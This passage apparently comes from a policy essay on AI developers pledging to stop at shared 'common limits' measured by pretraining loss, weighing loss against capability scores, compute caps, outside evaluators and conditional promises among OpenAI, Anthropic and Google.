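A developer can also offer to stop at a fixed level of capability if the others promise the same. Nobody then has to name the leader, because whichever company reaches the limit first has to stop first. In November OpenAI's chief scientist suggested something like this. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for pretraining loss as a measure that developers could share. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal, under which developers would commit not to cross "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's scale, not far below the 0.732 of its unreleased model.

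An agreement of this kind replaces the dispute over who leads with one over how to measure models. Read literally, a limit of 0.7 would have stopped Anthropic in March 2023, when its first Claude model scored 0.313. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models break text into more pieces per word, which lowers the loss on each piece. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for and that they had made no specific proposal. Davidmanheim thought a good-faith offer shouldn't leave rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, was less concerned and thought each company's progress along its own curve mattered most at first. A company could promise to stop after a stated improvement on its own present model, though companies that started at different levels would then stop at different levels.

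Pretraining loss also doesn't capture the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored only 137. A limit set between those two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

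Kaplan adds that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making its products worse, for instance by changing how the last part of pretraining runs. Customers don't choose products by their loss, so the company would give up almost nothing. Looking worse on a broad capability index is harder, because the company must either sell a weaker product or lie about its scores, which auditors could catch. He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how far AI is automating research.

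His argument is weaker for internal models. A model that is never sold has no customers, so a company could test it in poor settings and report a low score without losing sales. Outside evaluators would have to test those models, so common limits need outside evaluators too, although for the simpler task of comparing one model with a fixed threshold.

Other rules that don't require identifying a leader also avoid capability scores. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman preferred caps on computing power or a compulsory wait before a company uses a new model, because better training methods would accumulate while models were limited. Each company can apply such a wait to its own best model without knowing how other companies' models compare.

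The second promise in Appendix A also depends on how careful Anthropic's competitors are, not on who is ahead. But it applies only if there is strong evidence that all of them are careful, so one careless company would release Anthropic from it. If every company made the same promise, each could start with weak safeguards, wait for evidence that the others had strong ones, and keep its promise for ever without improving anything. A conditional offer avoids this deadlock only if it sets a date for all the signatories to act.

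One company still has to publish first, but it needn't be the leader. OpenAI released its loss figures on 22 November, and Pachocki acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Anthropic responded with its own figures twelve days later. Neither company had established who was ahead. People soon asked Google to publish its figures too. The exchange covered only information and didn't commit either company to slow down.
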